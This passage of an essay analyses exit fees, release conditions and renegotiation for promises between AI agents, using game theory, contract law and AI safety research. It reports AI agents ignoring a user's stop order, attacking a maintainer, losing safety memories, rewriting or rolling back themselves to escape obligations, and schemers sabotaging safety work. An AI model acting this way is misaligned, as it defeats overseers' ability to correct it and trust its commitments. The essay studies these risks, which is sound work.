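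They might use a smart contract, a program that many computers run on a shared record called a blockchain, so that neither party can quietly change it. The program could hold B's payment, send A 6 after each night's output and return 6 to B after each missed night. But it can read only what is on the blockchain, so it needs a data feed, called an oracle, to record the fire there.

Oracles work best for simple facts that many people record anyway. From 2017 to 2019, the insurer AXA sold Fizzy, which used a smart contract to pay passengers automatically if flight data showed their flight had arrived at least two hours late. Passengers had no control over the data, and nobody had to decide whose fault the delay was.

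Data feeds can also be badly wrong. In June 2019, one gave the trading platform Synthetix a price for the Korean won that was about 1,000 times too high. An automated trader made more than a billion dollars in paper profits before its owner agreed to reverse the trades. Taking the median of several independent feeds would protect A and B from a single faulty one. The drafted clause requires two monitors to agree for the same reason.

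Another kind of oracle lets anyone submit an answer with a deposit, and accepts the answer unless someone objects in time. This resembles the notice and objection procedure for treaties. In one such system, UMA, holders of its digital tokens vote on disputed answers. In March 2025, they decided a bet on the website Polymarket as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the countries hadn't yet signed one. A single holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. A and B would be safer with an arbiter that had no financial stake in the answer.

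Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems that would make agents' dealings safer without changing the agents themselves. They compare these systems to traffic lights, and changes to the agents to driver training. Their proposals include:

- commitment devices, which enforce agreements between agents;
- certification, which verifies claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use;
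- identity binding, which links an agent to a legally recognised person or company; and
- rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions.

Identity binding would be especially useful for the clause's monitors. Chan and colleagues warn that someone acting anonymously can create many fake identities. Without a check on who runs the monitors, A could run all three itself and report a fire that never happened. If C later found that A had lied, a rollback could help, for example by reversing a payment. But as Chan and colleagues note, a rollback system doesn't determine when someone should use it, so A and B would still need to write those conditions.

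B might also want to know whether A has changed since it made the promise. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. This is practical for language models, since the secure mode on one generation of Nvidia chips slows language models by less than 7%. B could therefore check every night that A was still running the agreed code, and check the monitors in the same way. The hardware has weaknesses, and researchers have extracted secrets from it by measuring, for example, how long memory access takes. Even a perfect proof would show only that a monitor was running the right program. If someone had unplugged the monitor's network cable, the program would correctly report that it couldn't reach the data centre.

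The fire service and the data centre's insurer may be the best sources of evidence about a fire. Both will investigate it for their own purposes, and an insurer that has to pay for the damage has a strong reason to look for fraud. Their investigations are much too slow to guide what A does that night, but they could give C good evidence during the following 60 days.

### Stopping a contract that runs itself

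If a smart contract accepts a false report of a fire, it may keep sending money to the wrong party until someone stops it. Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, addresses this problem for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. It would cover A and B's contract only if that contract carried out such an agreement. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article's requirements include access controls, a way to archive transactions and code, and a mechanism for safely terminating or interrupting the contract.

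Such a mechanism differs from a release condition because it can stop the program from making payments while A may still owe B the job. It also raises a question of standing, since whoever controls it may be able to end the arrangement without B's consent. If A's operator controlled it, A might in practice be able to leave whenever it liked. It would be better to let C control it and write down when C may use it.

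In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A Frankfurt School policy paper (2026) supports the deletion and calls the provision impracticable.

The member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Disagreements within the Parliament's largest political group interrupted the Parliament's own talks, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Article 36 stays in force unless the Parliament and the governments adopt a final text that removes it. If they do, A and B could still include a way to stop their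 smart contract, but the law would no longer require one.

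## Should an agent be able to pay or renegotiate its way out?

The fire clause for the data job needs monitors, a signed statement and an arbiter. With an exit fee, B only has to check that the money has arrived.

The right fee is hard to choose. Suppose again that the remaining work is worth 70 to B, B has already paid, and the work may cost A anything from 0 to 100. A leaves whenever the work would cost more than the fee.

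| Exit fee | Chance that A leaves | B's average result | A's average cost, including fees | Average gain to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 70% | 42 | 25.5 | 16.5 |
| 60 | 40% | 66 | 42 | 24 |
| 70 | 30% | 70 | 45.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 0% | 70 | 50 | 20 |

With a fee of 70, A leaves exactly when the work would cost A more than it is worth to B, and A never has to reveal that cost. A slightly wrong fee does little harm, but a very low one loses most of the promise's potential benefit.

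### Levelled commitment contracts

Sandholm and Lesser call an agreement that a party can leave by paying a fee a levelled commitment contract, because the fee determines how strongly the agreement binds. In their version, either side can leave, and each has its own fee. This makes the decision to leave harder, since each side would rather collect the other's fee than pay its own.

The game has two stages. In the first, a buyer and a seller either agree on a price and an exit fee for each of them, or make no contract. The buyer then learns the lowest price it could pay elsewhere, and the seller learns the best offer it could get elsewhere, but neither sees what the other has learned. In the second stage, first the seller and then the buyer announces whether it is leaving. Whoever leaves pays its fee, and the buyer no longer owes the price.

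The price is p, the buyer's fee for leaving is a, and the seller's is b. The buyer can buy elsewhere for v, and the seller has an outside offer of w. The buyer decides last, so its decision is the easiest place to start. If the seller has left, the buyer collects b. If the seller has stayed, the buyer pays p by staying or v + a by leaving, so it leaves when v < p − a, which happens with probability q.

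If the seller leaves, it gets w − b. If it stays, there is a chance q that the buyer will leave, which would give the seller w + a. Otherwise it gets p. So the seller leaves when

w − b > q(w + a) + (1 − q)p,

which rearranges to

w > p + (b + qa) / (1 − q).

A sincere seller, one that ignored what the buyer might do, would leave if w exceeded p + b. The real threshold is higher because a seller that leaves gives up the chance that the buyer will leave instead, in which case the seller would owe nothing and receive a.

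### A deal that only works with exits

In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, the buyer's outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller's outside offer anything from 0 to 110. On average, the buyer could pay 50 elsewhere and the seller could earn 55. The buyer would therefore accept a binding contract only at 50 or less, and the seller only at 55 or more, so no price suits both.

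Now let the price be 52.5, the buyer's fee 30 and the seller's fee 20. The buyer leaves if its outside price is below 52.5 − 30 = 22.5, so q is 0.225. The seller's threshold is

52.5 + (20 + 0.225 × 30) / 0.775 ≈ 87.0.

A sincere seller would leave at 72.5. The table shows the three possible outcomes. The buyer's payoffs are negative because it is paying to have something done.

| Outcome | Chance | Buyer's average payoff | Seller's average payoff |
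|---|---|---|---|
| Seller leaves | 20.9% | −30.0 | 78.5 |
| Seller stays, buyer leaves | 17.8% | −41.3 | 73.5 |
| Both stay | 61.3% | −52.5 | 52.5 |
| **Average with the contract** | | **−45.8** | **61.7** |
| Average without a contract | | −50.0 | 55.0 |

The exits make possible a deal that leaves the buyer 4.2 better off on average and the seller 6.7.

The two sides would gain about 15 together, rather than 10.9, if they could see each other's options and always parted when the seller's outside offer was higher than the buyer's outside price. Some of the difference comes from both sides waiting for the other to leave. Suppose the seller could earn 80 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for 30. If the seller left, it would keep 60 after paying its fee, which is more than the contract price of 52.5, and the buyer would pay only 10 after receiving the fee. But the seller stays, because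 there seems to be a 22.5% chance that the buyer will leave and the seller will end up with 110. The buyer stays too, so they carry out a contract that neither wants.

### What the theorems say

Sandholm and Lesser prove that such deals exist whether the two sides announce their decisions in turn or at the same time. They also prove a more general result about contracts that would have worked without exits. For any binding contract, some levelled contract gives both sides a higher average payoff, provided that the buyer has some chance of finding a price below the seller's average outside offer and the seller's possible offers have an upper limit. A matching result holds with the roles reversed.

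The proof sets the seller's fee so high that the seller never leaves, raises the price very slightly, and sets the buyer's fee at the price minus the seller's average outside offer. The seller then gets the same amount on average whether the buyer stays or leaves, and the buyer leaves only when it can find a price below the seller's average outside offer.

These results assume that both sides care only about their average payoff, that their outside options are independent, and that each knows how likely the other's options are. If both sides have uncertain prospects and one misjudges the chances, its mistake can hurt the other as well.

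The side left behind also needs a good enough alternative. If the seller turned down other work to make the contract, its remaining options may be worth less than what the buyer will pay elsewhere. Parting then makes the two worse off in total, and no fee can change that. B would lack a good alternative if nobody else could run tonight's job.

When software agents use these contracts, each side wants to announce its decision last, so that if the other leaves, it can claim it was going to stay. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that both sides send encrypted decisions and exchange the keys only after both messages have arrived. Agents might also leave and rejoin the same deals endlessly. Fees that rise over time can prevent this.

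### Who sets the fee?

*Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) gives methods for calculating the thresholds at which agents leave and for finding the best price and fees, including for contracts between more than two agents. But the person choosing the fees may not know enough about the agents to use these methods.

The agents could instead bargain over the fee along with the price. In *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, An and Lesser simulated markets with 2 to 20 buyers and 2 to 20 sellers. They compared bargained fees with fixed fees of 0, 10, 20 and 40, and with fees of 10% or 30% of the price. They measured the total cost of completing all the tasks, as a multiple of the lowest possible cost.

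| How the fee was set | Agents that considered only immediate gains | Agents that looked ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Fixed at 0 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Fixed at 20 | 2.53 | 3.57 |
| Fixed at 40 | 2.65 | 3.63 |
| 30% of the price | 2.54 | 3.55 |

Bargaining did best with both kinds of agent. Free exit did worst and led to four times as many departures as a fee of 10. Even with bargaining, the agents spent more than twice the lowest possible amount. An and Lesser wrote simple rules for the agents to follow, so the results are weak evidence about language models, which may bargain quite differently.

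Bargaining could still set the wrong fee. If B exaggerated the work's value and persuaded A to accept a fee of 95, A would do the work at a cost of 90 even though it was worth only 70. The average gain would fall from 24.5 to 21.4, which is still much higher than with a fee of 30.

### Is paying as good as performing?

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't, "and nothing else". On this view, every contract already has an exit fee, which a court sets after the breach.

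Economists later developed this into the theory of efficient breach. Steven Shavell showed in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1980) that if a promisor has to pay what performance was worth to the promisee, it will break the contract only when performing would cost more than that. The row with a fee of 70 in the first table shows this case. Shavell also found that these damages give the promisee too little reason to be careful about relying on the promise, because they cover whatever it loses. B might spend heavily on plans that depend on the nightly job, knowing that A would have to cover the loss. A fee fixed in advance avoids this because it stays at 70 however much B spends.

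Seana Shiffrin objected to the moral view behind the theory in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007). She argued that people are morally required to do what they promised, and may not substitute money just because that suits them better. She worried that a legal system which treats breach as an ordinary business choice makes it harder for people to maintain the habits that promising depends on.

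This is a strong objection to reading an exit fee into every promise. If A promises to run the job and says nothing about leaving, B has not agreed to accept 70 instead. The objection is much weaker when A and B have written the fee into the promise, because A then keeps its promise whether it runs the job or pays. But B should know which kind of promise it is getting. "I will run the job" and "I will run the job or pay you 70" may be worth the same money to B, but only the first assures B that the job will be done.

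Some evidence supports Shiffrin's worry about habits. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently stopped seeing lateness as wrong and begun to see it as something they could buy. The fine was small, so a fee equal to the full harm might have worked better.

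Daniel Friedmann objected on different grounds in *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (1989), arguing that a promisor who wants to leave should ask the promisee first. The customer who offers A 15 a night for the last ten nights would pay 150 in total. With an exit fee of 70, A would keep 80 of that. If A needed B's consent, B could ask for part of the 80. Both arrangements move the machines to the customer who values them most, though the consent requirement does so only if the talks succeed. The fee gives A the whole benefit of the better offer, so B should pay less at the start in return.

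The wording of an exit fee can affect whether a court enforces it. English courts refuse to enforce a sum payable for breach if it is out of all proportion to the promisee's legitimate interest in performance. In *Cavendish Square v. Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that this rule applies only to the consequences of a breach. A and B would therefore be safer with a clause that lets A leave for a fee than with one that penalizes A for stopping.

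### When the agent can't pay, or money doesn't help

A software agent may own nothing. If B can collect only 20 from A, a fee of 70 works like a fee of 20. A leaves whenever the job would cost more than 20, which happens 80% of the time, and the average gain falls to 12.

One remedy is for A to deposit the fee with C, the arbiter, when it makes the promise. C can then pay B even if A has since rewritten itself or disappeared. But deposits tie up money. An operator whose agents have made 1,000 such promises would have to set aside 70,000 units. An insurer or a large company could guarantee the fees instead, but a single software fault might make all 1,000 agents leave on the same night, and the guarantor would need enough money to cover all their fees.

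Even a fully funded fee influences A only if A cares about losing the money. An agent with a generous budget and instructions to finish another project at any cost might pay 70 without considering whether the job was worth more to B. The calculations above assume that A weighs the fee against its own costs.

Some harms are also too serious for a fee to make up for. Suppose A has promised to watch a hospital patient's oxygen level overnight. No payment to the hospital would compensate for the patient's death, and the patient was not a party to the contract. Sandholm and Lesser count only the two parties' payoffs, so an exit that benefits both can still be terrible for someone else.

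For promises like this, it makes more sense to require a replacement than a payment. A could leave only once another agent or a nurse had confirmed that they were watching the patient. The data job could require a fee on ordinary nights and a replacement on nights when B's customers would be in danger without the output.

### Asking to change the promise

A and B might also agree on new terms when the time comes. They would then know much more than they did at the start, and could find solutions that paying a fee would not allow, such as running the job every second night.

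The risk is that A will use its power to stop as a threat. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), a group of men agreed in San Francisco to work a salmon season in Alaska for $50 or $60 each, plus two cents a fish. Once they arrived, they stopped work and demanded $100. The company's superintendent couldn't find replacements so far from San Francisco, and agreed. A federal appeals court held that the company didn't owe the extra money, because the men had promised nothing new in return for it.

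American courts are now more willing to enforce a contract change that is fair given circumstances the parties did not anticipate. An exit fee helps with the remaining problem by limiting what A can threaten. If A must pay 70 to leave, B can refuse an unreasonable demand and still get the value of the work.

Talks can also fail when both sides want a deal. Suppose the remaining work will cost A 95, and there is no exit fee. B would be glad to release A for any payment above 70, and A would be glad to pay anything below 95. But if A insists on paying 72 and B insists on receiving 93, they may fail to agree.

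### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study a way to limit the damage from such failures. In their model, each side submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code.

In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for two people. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get 0. Each person may believe that the other's program will give way when it faces a stubborn one. If both act on this belief, they both submit stubborn programs and never meet.

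A renegotiating program contains the original program and adds some steps:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original program.
2. It works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If another outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody, it checks whether both programs propose the same improvement.
4. If they do, it carries out that improvement. Otherwise it follows its original program.

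In the example, both programs could propose slot 3 whenever the original versions would fail to agree. Each person would then get 1 instead of 0, without either program softening its opening demand.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea. For instance, two countries that would have fought over territory could hold a lottery instead, with each country's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war.

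DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that neither side expects to lose by adding these steps, provided each is certain that the other won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. The two programs might still propose different improvements, repeating the original disagreement. To deal with this, each program can announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set may depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed beforehand picks one of the shared outcomes.

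Under similar assumptions, neither side then has a reason to avoid such a program, and if both use one, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could get from an efficient outcome (one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). In the meeting example, that minimum is 1. The reasoning is that A can safely offer B a fallback that is no better for B than giving in completely, because such an offer gives B no reason to bargain harder.

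For the data job, suppose the efficient deals are those in which A pays B between 70 and 95 for its release. The worst of these for A costs it 95, and the worst for B gives it 70, which are the same results as if A ran the job. So if failed talks mean that A keeps its original promise, the theorem adds nothing. It helps if failed talks would lead to something worse, such as a dispute that cost A 120 and left B with 40. The programs would then at least fall back on the original promise, although the theorem doesn't determine how A and B would share the 25 they could save by ending it.

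### What would have to be true of real agents

The model assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, but B doesn't know what the work will cost A. It also assumes that the programs can read each other exactly, including how each would have responded to a different program. Even if B could inspect all of A's weights, it couldn't easily work out how A would have bargained with someone else.

In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, set out further work on these problems in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. The agenda also reports a flaw in the 2024 method. The program offers its fallback even to an opponent that has started to bargain harder, so the opponent risks little by being aggressive. Offering the fallback only to an opponent that shows restraint seems to fix this, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed it formally.

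An agent may also demand more from the start because it knows that a breakdown will do it little harm. DiGiovanni considers two safeguards. The first requires A to make the same demand whether or not B agrees to use the fallback. The second, stricter one requires A to demand only what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that B would refuse. An agent that always asks for 60% meets the first safeguard, but it fails the second if it would have asked for only 50% when it expected no fallback. Whether agents need to meet the stricter safeguard is still an open question.

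The agenda also warns that early decisions could rule out these methods. For example, a developer might, for good safety reasons, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If the system had no way of reaching a human, this rule could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that others can threaten instead of something that matters. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for such cases. The exception would need very careful wording, because it would allow an agent to rewrite its goals when nobody could supervise it.

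A and B may not need to read each other's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements based on promises that an outsider can check afterwards by watching what the parties do. In one scheme, two countries that both claim a sea passage write their moves on paper instead of sending ships. They agree beforehand what each pair of moves will lead to, making war less likely in the case where both would have sent their navies. The scheme relies on the countries choosing the same moves on paper as they would have made in reality. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce the result, since anyone can see whether the countries followed it. A and B could send C sealed offers for A's release and promise that A will run the job if the offers don't match. C would only have to open the offers and check whether the output arrived.

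## Does a stated exit make an agent less likely to rewrite its obligations away?

Exit fees and sealed offers help B only if A still regards itself as bound when the time comes to pay or perform. An agent that can change itself could dishonestly rewrite its obligation away and pay B nothing. Release conditions are included in the hope that an honest way out will give the agent less reason to do this.

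### What rewriting a promise involves

A could get rid of its promise in several ways. It could delete the note in its memory that records the promise, edit the file that describes what kind of agent it is, or remove the instruction that starts the job each night. If it can train itself, it could adjust its weights until old promises no longer influence its behavior. It could also hand its work to a successor that has no information about B. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also lists workflow rules, learned skills and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) as things such agents can change while running.

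Some agents already have permission to edit their own self-descriptions. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for operating personal AI agents, published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The maintainer's account, in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reproduces the file that set the agent's personality. The last lines invite the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and an earlier line requires it to tell the user about any change. The file also says "Don't stand down", and the agent's anonymous operator didn't know when that line had appeared. The maintainer thinks the operator probably wrote some of the file and the agent the rest, but can't prove it. A written self-description is the easiest part of an agent to read, but B can't tell from reading it who changed it unless someone has kept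 a history of the edits.

An agent can also lose an obligation by accident. Willison quotes Summer Yue, who asked her agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction in the process. The agent kept clearing out old emails while she was ordering it to stop.

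*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a slower way for this to happen. Some agents favour memories linked to successful tasks, whether or not those memories are safe. Once such an agent drops a safety-critical memory, its later versions have no record that the constraint existed, and only a human can restore it. A's note about B would be at particular risk, because B has already paid and keeping the promise can only leave A worse off.

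An agent's dispositions can fade, as well as its records. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers gave a coding agent strategies distilled from its own earlier work. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The experiment tested refusals rather than promises, but a disposition to keep promises could presumably fade the same way. A release condition wouldn't prevent this, since the agent isn't trying to get out of its promises.

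Restoring an agent's original self-description may not fully undo the effects of changing it. Tallam gave a language model a self-description that stressed caution, then replaced it with one that stressed quick, decisive answers, and let the model build up memories while users rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the cautious description but kept the memories. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The original agent scored 2, the edited one 7 and the restored one 5.4, so (5.4 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 68% of the change remained.

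That test used one model and five tasks. In a larger pilot with two other models, the restored agents' answers again remained far from the original ones. But editing the description had almost as large an effect when the agents had no memories, and Tallam accepts that the pilot can't show that memory was the cause. If the first result holds more widely, B wouldn't be safe even after A's operator restored a deleted line about keeping promises.

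Handing over to a successor raises a different problem. Tang and colleagues cite a standard result about commitments, that one agent can't directly commit another, so A can't bind its replacement by announcing that "whoever takes over will run the job". A could promise not to hand over until the replacement has made its own promise to B. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) considers the same problem for permissions and argues that an agent's good record doesn't establish that its descendant deserves the same trust.

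*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) deals with copying and rollback as well as replacement. Rollback, which restores an agent to an earlier saved state, would be an especially clean way to escape a promise, because a copy of A saved the day before it dealt with B has never promised B anything.

### A small model of the choice

The following model, based on the data job and using invented numbers, illustrates how an exit could reduce deliberate rewriting.

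As before, the remaining work is worth 70 to B, B has already paid, and the work may cost A anything from 0 to 100. Suppose A won't break a promise while it has a disposition to keep its word, but it can remove this disposition at a cost of 60. The 60 might include the technical work, the risk of getting caught and the loss of future business. After rewriting itself, A neither does the work nor pays a fee. A chooses whichever option costs it least, and any claim it makes about its costs is true.

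Under a rigid promise, A performs when the work costs 60 or less, and rewrites itself in the other 40% of cases. When it performs, the work costs it 30 on average.

A's expected cost = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42

B's expected value = 0.6 × 70 = 42

Between them they gain nothing. They would have gained 20 if A had been unable to rewrite itself.

Suppose the promise also has an event clause that frees A, without payment, when the work actually costs more than 80. A still performs when the cost is up to 60, but it now rewrites itself only when the cost is between 60 and 80, which happens 20% of the time.

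A's expected cost = 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 30

B still gets 42, because the clause releases A only from work that A would have escaped anyway.

If A can instead exit for a fee of 50, it does the work when that costs 50 or less, at an average cost of 25, and otherwise pays the fee. It never rewrites itself, because paying the fee is cheaper than rewriting.

A's expected cost = 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 37.5

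B's expected value = 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60

| Terms of the promise | A performs | A rewrites itself | A's expected cost | B's expected value | Gain to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 60% | 40% | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Event clause above 80 | 60% | 20% | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Exit fee of 50 | 50% | 0% | 37.5 | 60 | 22.5 |
| Exit fee of 70 | 60% | 40% | 42 | 42 | 0 |

A stated exit can reduce rewriting and still result in less work being done. With a fee of 50, A runs the job less often than under the rigid promise, and B is better off only because it values the money. If B needs the output itself, for example to keep its customers safe, the fee leaves B worse off.

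In the last row, the fee has no effect. A fee of 70 was best when A could not rewrite itself, but now A can do so for 60, so it ignores the fee and behaves as it would under a rigid promise. For the fee to work, B has to accept one below the cost of rewriting, which it may not know. A fee of 59 would produce a joint gain of 23.9, and a fee of 61 would produce none.

Depositing the fee with C removes this difficulty, because A can't save the money by rewriting itself. A fee of 70 then works again.

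The model depends heavily on the assumption that A's disposition to keep its word doesn't also stop A from removing that disposition. An agent that followed Gauthier's test would count rewriting as another way of breaking a promise, and would reject it as long as the promise still left the agent better off. Whether a general drive to preserve one's goals would protect promises is a separate question.

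The model also leaves out A's promises to others, so each act of rewriting does more harm than the table suggests.

### A successor that thinks the promise was foolish

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that no promise would bind a sufficiently capable AI. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine a young AI that humans could still shut down. It offers to spend much of the universe's resources on a future that people would like, provided they let it grow into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse.

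Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to value keeping promises for its own sake. They think people do because a general distaste for cheating was easier for evolution to produce than honesty only when reputation was at stake, and they doubt that training an AI would produce the same distaste. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish it for breaking it. They compare it to the European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

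Even if the young AI could bind itself, people wouldn't know whether it had. It might promise sincerely, then mature and decide the promise was foolish. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at four, but warn against relying too much on this analogy. The AI could offer tools for reading its mind, but people couldn't tell whether the tools worked.

In the model, this amounts to a rewriting cost near zero, and a stated exit can't do much when rewriting is that easy. If rewriting costs A only 5, A rewrites itself in 95% of cases under the rigid promise and in 75% with the event clause. B gets 3.5 either way. A fee of 50 has no effect, and one small enough to work, such as 4, would still leave B with less than 7.

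Yudkowsky and Soares also explain how untrustworthy agents make it harder for trustworthy ones to trade. Their example is a used car priced at $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't tell whether the car works should want at least an 80% chance that it does.

B faces a similar choice before it pays A. Suppose some agents have a rewriting cost of 60, while others have a cost of zero and will take B's money and do nothing. A reliable agent needs a price that covers its expected cost. Under the rigid promise, that price is at least 42, which is also the most a reliable agent's promise is worth to B, so B must be certain that A is reliable. With the event clause, B needs to be only 30 / 42 = 71% sure. With the fee of 50, it needs to be 37.5 / 60 = 62.5% sure. Exits therefore help B when it isn't sure an agent is reliable, but they don't help if most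 agents are unreliable.

Promises would be much easier to trust if each side could see how the other makes decisions. In 2014, researchers at MIRI described FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages. People can't inspect an AI this thoroughly. They would also have to work out what a superintelligence that developed from the AI would decide, which is much harder than finding out whether the AI means what it says now.

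### Bargaining with weaker AIs

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AIs may keep deals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes bargaining with these weaker systems. A schemer is an AI that hides its own aims and works against its developers when it can. The proposal covers schemers with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

The developer would ask the schemer, for instance, to stop sabotaging safety research or to demonstrate how dangerous it is. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. A third party would hold most of the money in escrow until the terms are met. Years later, people with better tools would examine the saved records and decide whether the AI had kept the agreement.

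Escrow works much like A's deposit. If the AI drops the deal, it loses the money, however easily it can rewrite itself. In the model, a deposit of 50 would give B an expected payoff of 60 even from an agent with a rewriting cost of zero, so B would no longer need to tell the two kinds of agent apart. Escrow works only while the AI cares about the money and can't seize it. Redwood Research accepts that a more powerful AI might ignore the offer and try to take over.

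The early AI's developer will soon replace it with a stronger model, which may want something quite different and has no obligations to it. This gives the early AI a reason to help humans stay in control, since humans can at least make an agreement with it now. Lukas Finnveden similarly argues in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* that AIs with different values may come to prefer deals with humans to deals with each other.

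Finnveden also shows how quickly mutual distrust reduces the value of an offer. Suppose people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that they will follow through, and the AI halves that chance because it can't check the evidence, the offer is worth an eighth of all future resources to it. That might be enough to dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but not from one with much better odds. Finnveden finds small, short-term offers more promising, partly because a company could arrange the favour and show the AI the emails and recordings that prove it.

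Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer, for *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, that the AIs need only "act like they're able to make deals". They don't need a sense of honour, but they do have to remember the deal. Redwood suggests that the AI could write a summary for its developer to include in later prompts, or that the developer could train it on documents about the agreement, which would mean changing the AI to preserve a promise.

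*Honorable AI* goes further and disputes that an AI's promises must weaken as it grows more capable. It imagines an AI of human-level ability that never lies and can turn itself into an agent that will do what it says. Such an AI could truthfully promise to protect humanity from other AIs in exchange for half the universe, and then keep the promise as it improved itself. The essay argues that preserving a trait in yourself is far easier than building a new mind that has it. But learning to make such an AI might take a century, and the author finds the argument convincing only on some days. People would also need to recognise an honourable AI when they had made one, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not do this.

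The author also considers adding something like a release condition. Some honourable AIs might refuse the deal for fear of failing, so people could ask them only to do their very best and agree not to blame them for an honest failure. Another danger is that an AI facing something close to death if it refuses might feel free to say yes without meaning it, particularly if it thinks the terms are unfair. A harsh, rigid promise could then be worthless from the first day, while a promise with a reasonable exit might be more sincere.

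### When the promise is not to change

Sometimes the obligation is itself a ban on rewriting, like the rule against changing values without human approval in DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni would therefore let the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval if it is impossible to check in with humans.

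This exception is narrower than an ordinary event clause because it also limits what the AI may do after the event. DiGiovanni expects it to add very little risk of misalignment. But the AI would have to decide for itself that no human was reachable and that its new value was a surrogate goal, so the exception needs some parts of the fire clause. A rule about fault would stop the AI from cutting its own communications and then claiming that nobody had answered. Developers could also describe the permitted goal in advance and require the AI to submit the change for approval if it regained contact with people.

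The example supports exceptions for a different reason than the model does. DiGiovanni worries that the AI will obey the ban when obeying does harm, not that it will find a way around the ban. The same research agenda describes two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a disputed resource before either can check what the other has done. Both successors then stick to their demands, which can't both be met. If each commitment had included a release for this situation, the successors could have negotiated.

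### Could exceptions weaken every promise?

An agent that gets used to exceptions might instead begin to treat every obligation as negotiable. Parents at the Haifa day-care centres kept arriving late after the fine was removed, which gives some reason for concern. If developers reward an AI agent for finding valid exits in one kind of contract, it may start to look for them everywhere. The coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* became less careful about harmful requests merely by drawing on its past work. But that agent had made no promises, and the parents had never agreed to the fine as part of a bargain, so neither case closely resembles a written release condition.

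To estimate the damage such a habit would do in the model, suppose that an event clause makes A take promises less seriously, so that the cost of rewriting falls from 60 to 40. A now rewrites itself whenever the work costs between 40 and 80. That is 40% of cases, as many as under the rigid promise, and B gets 28 instead of 42. A fee of 50 would fail too, because A would rather spend 40 on rewriting itself. If the cost of rewriting fell only to 55, the fee would still work, but the event clause would leave B with 38.5.

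Rigid promises could also lead an agent into bad habits. An agent that rewrites itself to escape one promise knows how to do it again when the next becomes hard to keep, and it may have lost the disposition that made it hesitate.

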